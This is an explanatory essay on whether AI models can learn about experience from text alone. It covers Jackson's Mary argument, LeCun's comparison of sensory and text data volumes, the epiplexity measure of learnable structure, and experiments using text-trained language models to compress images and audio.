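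The main objection to the ability hypothesis is that Mary's new knowledge behaves like knowledge of a fact. Once she has seen red and green, she can think, "If seeing red is like this, then it is not like that." The philosopher Brian Loar pointed out that such a thought can be part of an inference, while a bare ability, such as being able to whistle, cannot. Another objection, from Sam Coleman's *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* (2009), is that a person needs to know what red is like before they can gain the ability to imagine or recognise it. If so, the abilities result from what Mary learned, and it remains an open question whether she learned a fact.

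Other critics argue that knowing how to do something is itself a way of knowing facts, which would undermine the contrast Lewis relied on. Daniel Stoljar suggests in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* that Lewis could answer them. Coleman's objection seems harder to answer. Lewis could reply that the trace in Mary's memory explains her abilities but is not itself knowledge. He would then need to explain why she can reason about what red is like in the way Loar described.

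### An old fact known in a new way

Many physicalists prefer to say that Mary learns something, but that what she learns is a fact she already knew in another way. Lois Lane knows that Superman can fly, and later she discovers that Clark Kent can fly. Her discovery is real, but it concerns the same man and the same fact. Similarly, Mary knew in the room that people who look at tomatoes are in a certain brain state. After her release she can think about that state with a phenomenal concept, which people normally get by having the experience. Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019), in *Notes to Qualia*, treat this reply as one version of a more general physicalist approach, the phenomenal concept strategy.

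The difficulty is explaining the new concept, which has to account for what Mary discovers. Chalmers suspects that any concept able to do this would bring in something non-physical. Lois's case shows why he might think so. She had two ways of thinking of one man because he had two sets of features, a cape and a pair of glasses. If Mary's brain state likewise has a feature that she notices only on her release, the physical description may have left out that very feature.

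If the reply works, a text-only model could have all the facts about colour and still lack a way of thinking about them. That would fit Chalmers's view that a being without senses could have only a partial grasp of "red". *Knowing what it's like* (2023) argues that knowledge of an experience can be anything from approximate to exact, so Lewis, who never tasted Vegemite, still had some knowledge of what it tastes like. A person who knows other salty foods could get fairly close. This argument is less help for a system that has never tasted anything, because it has no similar experience to start from.

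### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson gave up his own argument in the late 1990s. In *Postscript on Qualia* (Jackson, 1998), he argued that people still know what red is like when they are not looking at it because seeing red left a trace in memory. A false trace would give them the same knowledge, so he concluded that it had always been a mistake to say that only people who had seen red could know what it is like. The traces have purely physical causes. Jackson's rough rule was that people should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best explanation of those opinions requires. Physical causes explain Mary's new opinion about red, so that opinion gives her no reason to believe in anything non-physical.

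Jackson also suggested why it seems otherwise. Finding out that a drug slows a disease means putting together scattered observations. Seeing red, he suggested, delivers a similarly complicated fact about what is happening to the person, but all at once. Because it comes so easily, people mistake it for knowledge of a simple inner quality. This is close to Sutskever's idea of an exchange rate between text and images, since on both views the senses are a quick way to get information that a learner could also get slowly.

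Someone who believes in qualia can reply to Jackson's rule that the look of red is itself evidence, and that no theory about where the belief came from should override it. Chalmers, in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, describes a position called phenomenal realism, on which Mary does lack factual knowledge. Philosophers still disagree after more than a thousand published papers on the question, by the count in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*.

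### What the bits leave out

Lewis and Shannon both define information in terms of possibilities, but Shannon's are messages on a list that the sender and receiver share, and Lewis's are ways the world might be. A message often carries both kinds of information. If rain and dry weather are equally likely in Chicago, a conclusive forecast of rain carries one bit and also rules out the possibilities in which Chicago stays dry.

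In Mary's case, the number of bits in a message doesn't determine whether she can learn from it how red looks. Suppose she is given four unlabelled cards, coloured red, green, blue and yellow, and has no instruments to test them with. She has now seen red but doesn't know which card it is. A two-bit message is enough to identify it. If she had received the same two bits before seeing the cards, she would have learned only that red was, say, the third card, not how it looked. A code can only select among options the receiver already has, so it can't give her a new experience.

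Schwarz (2007) points out that Lewis's later theory of knowledge complicates his position. In that theory, an experience rules out possibilities directly, not through what it represents. Seeing red would then rule out the possibilities in which Mary is having some other experience, so it would seem to give her information after all. A physicalist can answer that this information is physical, because her brain would be in a different state in those possibilities.

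A digital photograph of a tomato shows what this means for training data. In a common format, each pixel is stored as three numbers from 0 to 255, which give the brightness of its red, green and blue light. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. Mary could print them in black ink and study them for a year, and she still wouldn't know what red looks like. If she displays the file on a colour television, she finds out at once. The bits are the same both times, but the television turns them into light, and her eyes and brain respond to the light.

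So an image file is a description too, and like the lectures, it leaves out whatever Mary lacked. If Lewis is right that no lesson could convey phenomenal information, adding images to a model's training data only adds more lessons. The model takes in pictures as tokens, just as it takes in words. Both kinds of token act directly on its network, as light acts on Mary's eyes, rather than being read as Mary reads a printout, so this directness does not set pictures apart from words. Claiming that a model experiences red when it processes a picture, but not when it processes a sentence, would require a theory of which computations produce experience, which Mary's story does not provide.

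Images give a model new skills, such as picking out the ripe tomatoes in a photograph, much as Lewis's machine makes templates. But Mary could already sort tomatoes in her room with a device that measures wavelengths. On Lewis's account, seeing colour gave her the ability to recognise, imagine and remember an experience, and a model could sort pictures perfectly without having any experiences.

The claim that information is neutral once someone has encoded it therefore holds only for what the encoding contains. If experience provides information of its own, encoded pictures and recordings lack that information just as text does, so the knowledge argument gives no reason to expect a multimodal model to succeed where a text-only model fails.

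### What a system can do and what it is like to be it

Strong AI, as defined here, depends on what a system can do, whereas Jackson's argument concerns what someone can know about experience. He also distinguished his argument from Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat. If surgeons gave other people Fred's eyes, those people would learn what his extra colour looks like, but they still would not know what it is like to be Fred. The argument also doesn't establish which systems have experiences, since Mary has many of them even in her black-and-white room.

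The 1982 version even implies that lacking qualia would not affect performance. Jackson held then that qualia have no effects on the physical world. He compared them to images in a Western, where one actor's fist moves across the screen and another actor's head jerks back. The projector produces both images, and the first does not cause the second. Similarly, he thought, events in the brain produce both the hurtfulness of a pain and the cry of "It hurts". Since typing an answer is a physical event, such qualia could make no difference to what a person or a machine types. They would also leave no trace in anything people have written, so ignoring them would not make a text predictor less accurate.

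This is awkward for Jackson's early view, because it means that qualia played no part in his writing a paper about them. Chalmers calls the general problem the paradox of phenomenal judgment. Others who believe in qualia hold that they do affect behaviour, so a system without them might do some things worse. Showing that it would do worse requires a separate argument that nothing else could produce the same behaviour, and Mary's story does not include one.

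The story isn't evidence that text is enough, either. Mary does first-rate science without ever having seen a colour, but only because Jackson stipulated that she had learned every physical fact. She could also see shapes and movement in black and white, which is much more than a text-only model gets. Finding out how much real people learn about colour without seeing it takes experiments, and psychologists have studied this in people born blind.

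## How much information text and the senses carry

The case for text assumes that writing captures enough of the world's structure. Yann LeCun, who argued for sensory grounding in the 2023 debate, disputes this by counting the bytes that text and the senses carry (a byte is eight bits). He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

### LeCun's count

LeCun explained the current version of his count to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in his company. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumes that each fibre carries about one byte a second. Two eyes deliver about two megabytes a second, or 1.15 × 10^14 bytes in four years. The text used to train a large model is about 3 × 10^13 tokens, or 9 × 10^13 bytes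 at about three bytes per token, so the two totals are practically equal.

The totals for the child and the model used to be far apart. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces an older version of the estimate, in which a nerve fibre carried ten bytes a second and the text came to 10^13 tokens of two bytes each. This gave 1.15 × 10^15 bytes for the child and 2 × 10^13 for the model, and LeCun said that the child had seen 50 times more data. The newer version divides the eye's rate by ten, triples the number of tokens and counts three bytes per token instead of two, so the ratio shrinks by a factor of 45. Training corpora have grown, but the biggest change is a different guess about how much data nerve fibres carry. The older version also converted tokens to words, at 0.75 words per token, which affects how long the text would take to read but not its size, because bytes were counted per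 token.

With the totals equal, LeCun's argument depends more on speed. He says a person would need about 400,000 years to read a model's training text. At the same three bytes per token, someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 17 bytes a second, while the eyes deliver two million. This difference is a good reason for a child to learn by looking, but it matters much less for a computer, which can process the whole corpus in one training run.

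LeCun also called text scarce, saying that 10^13 tokens was nearly all the good public text on the internet. His newer figure is three times that, but he is right that cameras can keep producing video long after developers run out of text. Whether the extra video helps depends on how much a model can learn from it.

### One person's reading and everyone's experience

A participant in an online debate about AI made the comparison for a single person and got a much larger gap, with about 10^15 bits from the senses and about 10^10 bits from language. The sensory figure agrees with LeCun's 1.15 × 10^14 bytes, which is about 9 × 10^14 bits. The language figure is also plausible. Frank (2023) put a soft upper bound of about 200 million words on the speech a person has heard by age 20, which is just under 10^10 bits at six characters a word and eight bits a character.

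The participant thought the gap partly explained why people can learn so much from so few words. By the time people start reading, they have already learned from their senses how objects behave. But the participant also pointed out that text is a compressed summary of what many people have sensed. If each of the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived took in 10^15 bits, humanity took in 10^26, and libraries hold some of what those people thought worth recording. A child who has watched the sky for four years without discovering that the Earth goes round the Sun can learn it from a single sentence.

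But when writers summarize, they leave out what every reader already knows, such as how far a full cup can tip before it spills. Text may therefore carry much more information about planets than one person's experience does, but less about cups.

### Where to count

Raw counts also depend on where someone measures between the eye and the muscles. According to *The restless brain*, about 10^10 bits a second reach the retina, about 10^6 leave it along the optic nerves, and about 10^4 arrive at the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) measures at the cones, the eye's colour-detecting cells. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, Zheng and Meister multiply 270 bits a second per cone by six million cones to get about 1.6 × 10^9 bits a second for one eye. They estimate that human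 behaviour runs at only about 10 bits a second.

Applying each rate to LeCun's 16,000 hours gives these totals:

| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Bytes by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10^10 | 7 × 10^16 |
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 × 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^16 |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's older rate | 1.6 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's newer rate | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.2 × 10^14 |
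| Optic nerves, *The restless brain* | 10^6 | 7 × 10^12 |
| Input to the visual cortex | 10^4 | 7 × 10^10 |
| Behaviour | 10 | 7 × 10^7 |

The text corpus has 9 × 10^13 bytes. The light reaching a child's retinas carries about 800 times as much, and the child's behaviour about a millionth as much. Other estimates vary just as widely. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, a forum post, estimates that the senses together take in about 159 petabytes over 30 years. That is more than a hundred times what LeCun's newer rate would give for the eyes, though according to the post the estimate is high and the data would compress enormously.

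*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the figure of 10 bits a second with the example of typing. If a typist produces ten characters a second, and each character carries about one bit for a reader who knows what came before, the typist's rate is 10 bits a second. Pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes adds no information, because the text is the same. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for speaking, reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube.

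Zheng and Meister's estimate measures the choices a person makes during a task, not what the person learns, so it doesn't show that nearly everything the eyes deliver is useless. A child who watches a ball bounce may learn something about balls without doing anything. Different tasks also depend on different details of a scene, so the eyes have to send far more than any one task needs. Others still dispute the estimate, but if it is even roughly right, a count of nerve signals is a very poor guide to how much information a person uses.

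### After compression

One obvious correction is to remove what each stream repeats. A frame of video is usually almost the same as the frame before it, and a reader can often guess the next word of a sentence. The calculation below rests on rough assumptions:

- A child's vision needs about as many bits as a high-definition video stream. Zimmer (2024), in the New York Times, gives about 5 million bits a second for such a stream, and Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* gives about 8 million.
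- An ideal predictor needs 2.44 bits per token of text. This is the lowest possible loss for language according to a formula that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take from earlier work. (They give it as 1.69 nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits.)

Over 57.6 million seconds, the video comes to between 3.6 × 10^13 and 5.8 × 10^13 bytes. The 3 × 10^13 tokens of text shrink to about 9 × 10^12 bytes, so vision now provides four to six times as much data as text. If the optic nerves carry only 10^6 bits a second, as *The restless brain* states, vision comes to 7 × 10^12 bytes, slightly less than text.

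Both sides of this calculation are approximate. Video software discards detail that viewers won't notice, but it doesn't exploit repetition such as a child seeing the same kitchen every morning, so a better compressor could shrink the visual stream a good deal further. No real model reaches the ideal loss for text. It is safest to conclude that the two streams are broadly similar in size, and that the choice of assumptions can make either one larger.

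LeCun would object to removing the redundancy. In the version that Le copied, he says that a system needs redundancy to learn by prediction. He has a point, because if no part of a video depended on any other part, a model couldn't predict any of it or learn from it. But the thousandth view of the same kitchen teaches less than the first, so the raw byte count overstates how much there is to learn.

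Compressed bytes also exaggerate how much information the senses carry, because lossless compression has to preserve every speck of static on a screen, which no learner can use. A better measure would leave out both repetition and noise.

### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues proposed such a measure in January 2026 and named it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It is the amount of structural information that a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. The definition works as follows:

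1. Set a limit, T, on the number of computing steps.
2. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible datasets within that limit.
3. For each program, add its own length in bits, |P|, to the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions, E[log₂ 1/P(X)].
4. Choose the program with the smallest sum. Its length is the epiplexity, S_T, and the bits still needed for the data are the time-bounded entropy, H_T.

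A long string of alternating zeros and ones has low epiplexity and low entropy, because a very short program predicts it perfectly. A string of coin flips also has almost no epiplexity, since the best program gives each side a chance of one half, but its entropy equals its length in bits. A dataset has high epiplexity only if a long program improves prediction enough to justify its length.

The limit on computing steps matters because data can contain structure that a learner lacks the computing power to find. An encrypted encyclopedia, for example, is useless without the key. Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for cryptographic random-number generators, which stretch a short key into a long sequence. Shannon's entropy counts only the bits of the key, but to a learner with realistic computing power, the whole sequence is noise with almost no structure. The researchers therefore treat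 information as depending on the learner as well as the data.

Nobody can search every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate the program's length from how the loss falls during training. Suppose a network reads four blocks of a million tokens each, and its loss averages 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits per token. The loss exceeds its final value of 3 by 3 bits per token in the first block and by 1 in the second, so the network has absorbed about 4 million bits of structure. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at its final value. The remaining 3 bits per token count as entropy.

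They illustrated this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch between 0 and 1 according to a fixed rule based on the values of each cell and its two neighbours. They trained networks to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like 48 steps later. Under a rule that produces a repeating pattern, the loss fell almost at once, so there was little to learn. Under a chaotic rule, it never fell. Under a rule that produces patterns which travel and collide, it kept falling slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short to write down, but only the last produced much structure that the networks could learn.

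The area under the curve is a shortcut that does not guarantee a valid upper limit on the program's length. A stricter method trains a "teacher" network on real data and a "student" network on new tokens the teacher generates, then adds up the bits it takes to correct the student's predictions at each step. This takes two to ten times as long. The shortcut usually gives a figure several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank similar datasets in the same order.

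### Text, chess and pictures

With the stricter method, Finzi and colleagues compared OpenWebText (a collection of web pages), records of chess games from the website Lichess, and CIFAR-5M (a large set of tiny pictures). They trained networks with up to 160 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, and limited the computation to 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations (FLOPs). They report measuring five billion tokens from each source in the main text but one billion in a caption. Five billion is probably correct, because their appendix gives the same number for the test data.

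The web pages had the most epiplexity, followed by the chess games and then the pictures. The pictures had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random, mostly the exact brightness of individual pixels. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total for all three sources. The comparison used equal numbers of tokens, where a token was one character of text or one grey pixel. Five billion tokens are enough for thousands of books or about five million pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

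To see what happens at larger scale, Finzi and colleagues turned to published scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

E is the loss that no amount of model size or data can remove, and the other constants differ between kinds of data. Finzi and colleagues estimated the structure in 10^12 tokens of each kind with 10^25 FLOPs, about the computation used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B. Text again had the most structure, and pictures had the least.

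They also derived a limit for unlimited computing power, S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β), where D is now the size of the dataset. For text, β is 0.285 and D₀ is 1.49 × 10^9. A trillion tokens then contain about 9 × 10^10 bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes. Putting their other constants into the formula gives the rest of this table:

| A trillion tokens of | Structure, in bits |
|---|---|
| Text | 9.0 × 10^10 |
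| Pictures as 32 × 32 codebook entries | 1.4 × 10^10 |
| Video as codebook entries | 7.5 × 10^9 |
| Pictures as 32 × 32 pixels | 5.0 × 10^9 |
| Pictures as 8 × 8 pixels | 1.3 × 10^9 |

Structure makes up about 3% of the information in the text and less than 0.2% of the information in the 32-by-32-pixel pictures. The formula also suggests that extra video is a poor substitute for text. Doubling the text adds about 64% more structure, compared with about 22% for video, presumably because much of the new video resembles the old. This weakens LeCun's point about scarcity, though the constants for pictures and video come from scaling laws published in 2020 and the calculation extrapolates a long way from them.

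### How far the result depends on the encoding

The main reason for caution, also in the table, is that recoding 32-by-32 pictures from pixels to codebook entries nearly triples their score. Finzi and colleagues think the codebook lets the network concentrate on higher-level features such as objects, because it no longer has to predict fine texture. Each codebook entry also covers a whole patch, so a trillion entries show far more of the world than a trillion pixels. And software learns the codebook from pictures beforehand, so the codebook already holds some of the structure, which the estimate doesn't count.

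Even the order of the data can change how much structure a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the networks learned more structure when the position came first. After some further training, the networks that saw the position first were also better at judging which player was ahead, though no better at solving chess puzzles. That is some evidence that epiplexity measures knowledge a network can reuse. Because order matters, a dataset doesn't have a single epiplexity score, and someone may yet find a way of presenting pictures that raises their score to the level of text's.

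The results also depend on which network does the learning. All the small-scale measurements used the GPT-2 design, which OpenAI built for text. It read each picture as a single line of 1,024 pixels, so each pixel came 32 tokens after the one directly above it. A network designed for pictures might learn more from them. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that using one kind of network can distort their figures, but they doubt this would reverse a large difference between datasets.

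That is reasonable for errors in settings such as the learning rate, but less convincing for the shortcut behind the large-scale estimate. If a network needed twice as many tokens to discover the same patterns, the area under its loss curve would double, and the data would appear to contain twice as much structure. Part of text's lead could therefore come from networks learning it slowly. The small-scale ranking, which used the stricter method, is better evidence that text contains more structure per token for networks like these.

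The score also doesn't indicate what the structure is about. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model can absorb a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a particular task. Eleven gigabytes of patterns from web pages would include grammar, history and programming, but perhaps very little about how to carry a full cup across a room.

### Predicting pixels or predicting something simpler

LeCun agrees that most of the detail in pictures is noise. He spent more than a decade trying to make networks learn about the world by predicting video, and found it much harder than learning from text. In his conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that a model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but it can't do the same for video because there are far too many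 possible next frames.

LeCun gave Gamble the example of a pen balanced upright on someone's hand. When the person lets go, anyone can predict that the pen will fall, but nobody can predict which way it will fall or what every pixel will look like a moment later. A network trained to predict the pixels has to attempt these impossible predictions along with the useful one, and he thinks this ruins the training.

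This is partly an exaggeration. A network can predict a picture one pixel at a time, with 256 options for each, as Finzi and colleagues' networks did. The unpredictable detail adds a fixed amount to the loss, and the network can still learn from the rest. But a high-definition frame has about two million pixels, so at 30 frames a second a network would have to make about 60 million predictions for each second of video. A network of limited size would use most of its capacity on detail that doesn't matter.

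LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each piece of video into a list of numbers that may leave out much of the detail. Another network uses the numbers for one piece to predict those for a missing or later piece. Training adjusts both networks so that the numbers retain as much as possible about the scene while remaining predictable. For the pen, they might record that it is falling and leave out the reflections on its surface. The main danger, which LeCun calls collapse, is that the encoder produces the same numbers for every input, making them perfectly predictable but useless for describing the scene.

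He compares this to the way scientists work. The ideal gas law predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity, without using the positions of individual molecules. The strange paths of the planets across the sky became easy to explain once astronomers described them as orbits around the Sun.

LeCun and Finzi's group agree about the noise but draw different conclusions from it. Finzi and colleagues think the shortage of structure in pictures helps explain why training on text improves such a wide range of abilities. LeCun thinks the structure is there and that predicting pixels is a bad way to find it. The codebook result gives him some support, since removing fine detail raised the score. However, he says cutting video into patches and predicting those doesn't work very well either.

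LeCun's examples from science also support the case for learning from text. The gas law and the orbits of the planets are abstractions that took people centuries to find, and both are now in textbooks. A model that reads about them gets the simplified description without extracting it from pixels. LeCun's case is strongest for abstractions that people use without writing them down, such as whatever lets a child catch a ball.

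Researchers cannot use epiplexity in its current form to decide between the two views. A JEPA model doesn't assign probabilities to pixels, so they have no code length for the original video to compare with the one for text. They would have to train models on each kind of data and test what the models can do.

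## Text-trained models as compressors of images and sound

Researchers can test the claim about bits without training anything new. They write out a photograph or recording as characters and count how many bits a model trained on text needs to store the file exactly. If the model needs fewer bits than software built for images or sound, something it learned from text is useful for another kind of data.

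### How predictions become a compressed file

Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress data into a file. The coder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to the probabilities the model assigned them. It keeps the share of the symbol that actually comes next, divides that share in the same way, and repeats this to the end of the data.

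Suppose a picture has three pixels, each dark, grey or bright. The model gives these options probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for the first pixel, and 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8 for a pixel that follows a dark one. The actual pixels are dark, dark and grey.

| Pixel | Model's probability | Range that remains | Penalty, −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Dark | 3/4 | 0 to 0.375 | 0.42 bits |
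| Grey | 1/8 | 0.28125 to 0.328125 | 3 bits |

Any number in the last range identifies the whole picture. The coder writes one down by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1, recording 0 when it keeps the lower half and 1 when it keeps the upper half. The digits 01001 lead to the range from 0.28125 to 0.3125, which lies inside the last range, so the picture takes five bits. The receiver runs the same model and checks which share the number falls in at each step. It gets dark, then dark again, then grey, which recovers the pixels exactly.

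The width of the final range is the product of the probabilities, 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/8 = 3/64. Picking out a range of width w takes about −log₂ w bits, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this range takes about 1 + 0.42 + 3 = 4.42 bits. Training adds up the same penalties. Rounding to whole digits adds less than two bits to an entire file, however long, so the compressed length of a large file practically equals the model's total cross-entropy loss.

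A bad predictor can also make a file longer. If the model had given grey a probability of one in a thousand, encoding that pixel would have taken about ten bits.

### Photographs and speech written out as text

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) ran the test on Meta's text model Llama 2 and on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family of models. Chinchilla was trained on websites, books and computer code, and its largest version has 70 billion parameters.

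For pictures, the researchers used patches of 32 by 64 pixels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They converted each patch to grey, making each pixel a number from 0 to 255, and laid the rows end to end to get 2,048 numbers. The models could reliably read only the 128 characters of the basic ASCII set, so the researchers halved each number, rounding down, and looked up the matching character. Pixels of brightness 130 and 131 both become 65, the code for a capital A, so the researchers stored the lost bit separately and counted it in the compressed size.

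They treated sound in much the same way. The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings sampled 16,000 times a second. The researchers cut each sample from two bytes to one and converted 2,048 bytes at a time, at most about an eighth of a second of speech. The model compressed each piece separately, with fixed weights and no explanation of what the garbled text represented.

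This table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG is a common format for storing pictures exactly, FLAC is its counterpart for sound, and gzip and LZMA2 are general-purpose compressors.

| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
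| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia, 3.2 million | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |

The largest Chinchilla model compressed images better than PNG and sound better than FLAC. The paper's abstract gives even better figures for it, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for sound, but later work quotes the ones in the table. The smallest Chinchilla model compressed images less well than PNG. On random data, which nothing can compress, the largest model produced a file slightly bigger than the original.

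These rates leave out the model itself, which the receiver needs to decode anything. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and the researchers were compressing one gigabyte. Once they counted the model, its rates became 14,048% for photographs and 14,021% for speech. Chinchilla saves about a tenth of a gigabyte per gigabyte of pictures compared with PNG, so it would have to compress roughly 1.3 terabytes of pictures before the savings made up for its own size.

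*Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers disagree about whether to count a model's parameters toward the compressed size. Anyone designing a file format has to count them. Counting them also prevents a model from scoring well by storing the test files, but this is a smaller worry for Chinchilla, because Delétang and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that its training text included pictures or recordings encoded as characters. The rates without the parameters are more informative about whether text taught the model anything useful about other data.

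### Small networks

The last row of the table is a reason not to credit text alone for the compression of images and sound. Delétang and colleagues trained the network in that row on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. It compressed Wikipedia better than LZMA2 did but more than doubled the size of photographs and speech.

That model may have been trained on too little text. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tested this with far more data in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*. They trained small networks, of up to about 20 million parameters, on 165 gigabytes each of text, images and sound, and on every mixture of the three at the same total size. The networks took raw bytes as input, so a failure could not be due to a tokenizer that suits words but not pixels. The test data came from other sources: Reddit posts, photographs of celebrities and LibriSpeech.

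The networks did well on any kind of data they had trained on. Even when their parameters counted toward the compressed size, the best ones compressed speech to 48.7% of its original size, against 53.8% for FLAC, and images to 28.5%, against 42.6% for PNG. JPEG-XL, a newer image format, did better than the networks at 26.0% in the paper's own results, although the abstract says they beat it. On kinds of data missing from their training, the networks did not beat the standard compressors. Training on 165 gigabytes of encyclopedias, books, patents and scientific papers did not produce a useful image compressor.

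Training on mixed kinds of data did not help either. A network trained on 33 gigabytes of text alone compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text plus an equal amount of pictures or sound. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks and datasets like theirs, which is sensible because the Chinchilla results show that size matters. Text-trained models seem to become able to compress unfamiliar data somewhere between 20 million and a billion parameters. The larger models were also trained on much more text, including computer code, so size may not be the only cause.

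### Models trained on pictures and sound

*Understanding is Compression* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) drew the bolder conclusion that the better a model understands data, the better it can compress it. Their system, LMCompress, uses a different model for each kind of data. The journal version, *Lossless data compression by large models* (2025), reports that LMCompress reduced a sample of ImageNet photographs to 17.7% of their original size, less than half the size JPEG-XL achieved.

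LMCompress compressed images with Image GPT, which OpenAI had trained on pictures, and the published version compressed sound with a network trained on audio. Its best results therefore show the value of training on the right kind of data. The figures for text models, included for comparison, are more relevant here. Chinchilla's 48% for photographs, taken from Delétang and colleagues, is listed with 39% for JPEG-XL and 42% for WebP, another picture format. The comparison is rough, because Chinchilla compressed small grey patches and the other programs compressed whole colour pictures. Still, PNG was an easy format to beat. *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports drawbacks to applying language models naively to image compression.

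For sound, the same published paper tested the text-model method on three collections of speech. It beat FLAC easily on all of them but only about matched OptimFROG, a slower conventional program:

| Compressed size, % | LJSpeech | Common Voice | VoxPopuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAC | 41.3 | 35.5 | 40.0 |
| OptimFROG | 25.4 | 19.2 | 27.2 |
| Text-model method | 24.6 | 19.6 | 26.3 |
| LMCompress | 18.3 | 12.3 | 20.8 |

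In the earlier version, Li and colleagues had measured what a little training on sound adds. Meta's text model Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, compressed LibriSpeech to 22.5%. They then trained it further on 64 megabytes of speech, about an hour's worth at one byte per measurement, and the figure fell to 16.5%. So the text had left out something that the model could pick up from an hour of listening. (How much its earlier reading helped it to learn from that hour is a separate question.)

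### Recordings at full quality

All of these tests of text models on sound used recordings reduced to 8 bits per measurement, a quality at which hardly anyone distributes audio. CDs use 16 bits and recording studios often use 24. In March 2026, Long, Novack and Donahue repeated the test at 8, 16 and 24 bits in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*. They gave Llama 2, which had 7 billion parameters and no training on audio, 1,000 random pieces from each collection, each 1,024 measurements long. They also trained networks with 90 million parameters on audio. The table converts their compression ratios to percentages of the original size.

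| Bits | Collection | FLAC | Llama 2 | Network trained on audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | SC09 (spoken digits) | 105 | 56 | 48 |
| 8 | Beethoven (piano sonatas) | 59 | 75 | 13 |
| 8 | YouTube Mix (piano) | 63 | 78 | 24 |
| 16 | VCTK (speech) | 43 | 57 | 38 |
| 16 | LJSpeech (speech) | 59 | 67 | 48 |
| 16 | LibriSpeech (speech) | 57 | 61 | 47 |
| 16 | Birdvox (birdsong) | 43 | 57 | 40 |
| 16 | Epidemic Sound (sound effects) | 38 | 59 | 29 |
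| 16 | MusDB18 (all tracks) | 47 | 65 | 35 |
| 16 | MusDB18 (stereo mixes) | 53 | 79 | 48 |
| 16 | Commercial music | 57 | 79 | 54 |
| 24 | Commercial music | 61 | 93 | 68 |

FLAC beat the text model in every row except the first, SC09. When the researchers reduced the 16-bit collections to 8 bits, Llama 2 also won on one of these, Epidemic Sound, which it shrank to about 29% of its original size, compared with about 33% for FLAC. The SC09 win is weak evidence for the text model, because FLAC made those recordings larger. This may have happened because Long and colleagues had switched off some of FLAC's options, including the one for storing a difficult passage unchanged. A larger Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, did little better and often worse.

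Long and colleagues don't list LibriSpeech at 8 bits among their exceptions. Yet Delétang and colleagues found that the same 7-billion-parameter model compressed that collection to 23.1% of its original size, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. Long and colleagues used shorter pieces of audio and may have reduced the recordings to 8 bits differently, but they don't explain the conflict. Until someone does, the original result for sound looks fragile even for 8-bit audio.

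Text-trained models are at a clear disadvantage on higher-quality audio. The extra bits record very fine differences in the sound wave, and much of that detail is noise. They also split each measurement across two or three characters, and training only on text gives a model no basis for treating every second character as much less important than the one before it. The small audio-trained networks beat FLAC by 18% on average at 16 bits but lost to it at 24.

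### Pattern-finding or knowledge of the world

Text-trained models find some structure in pictures and sound, even where specialised software compresses them better. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input while its weights stay fixed. Text is full of local patterns, such as the columns of a table or a name that keeps recurring, and a model that has learned to use them may do the same with rows of pixels. The alternative explanation is that the model learned from text how the world looks and sounds, and uses this to predict the next pixel.

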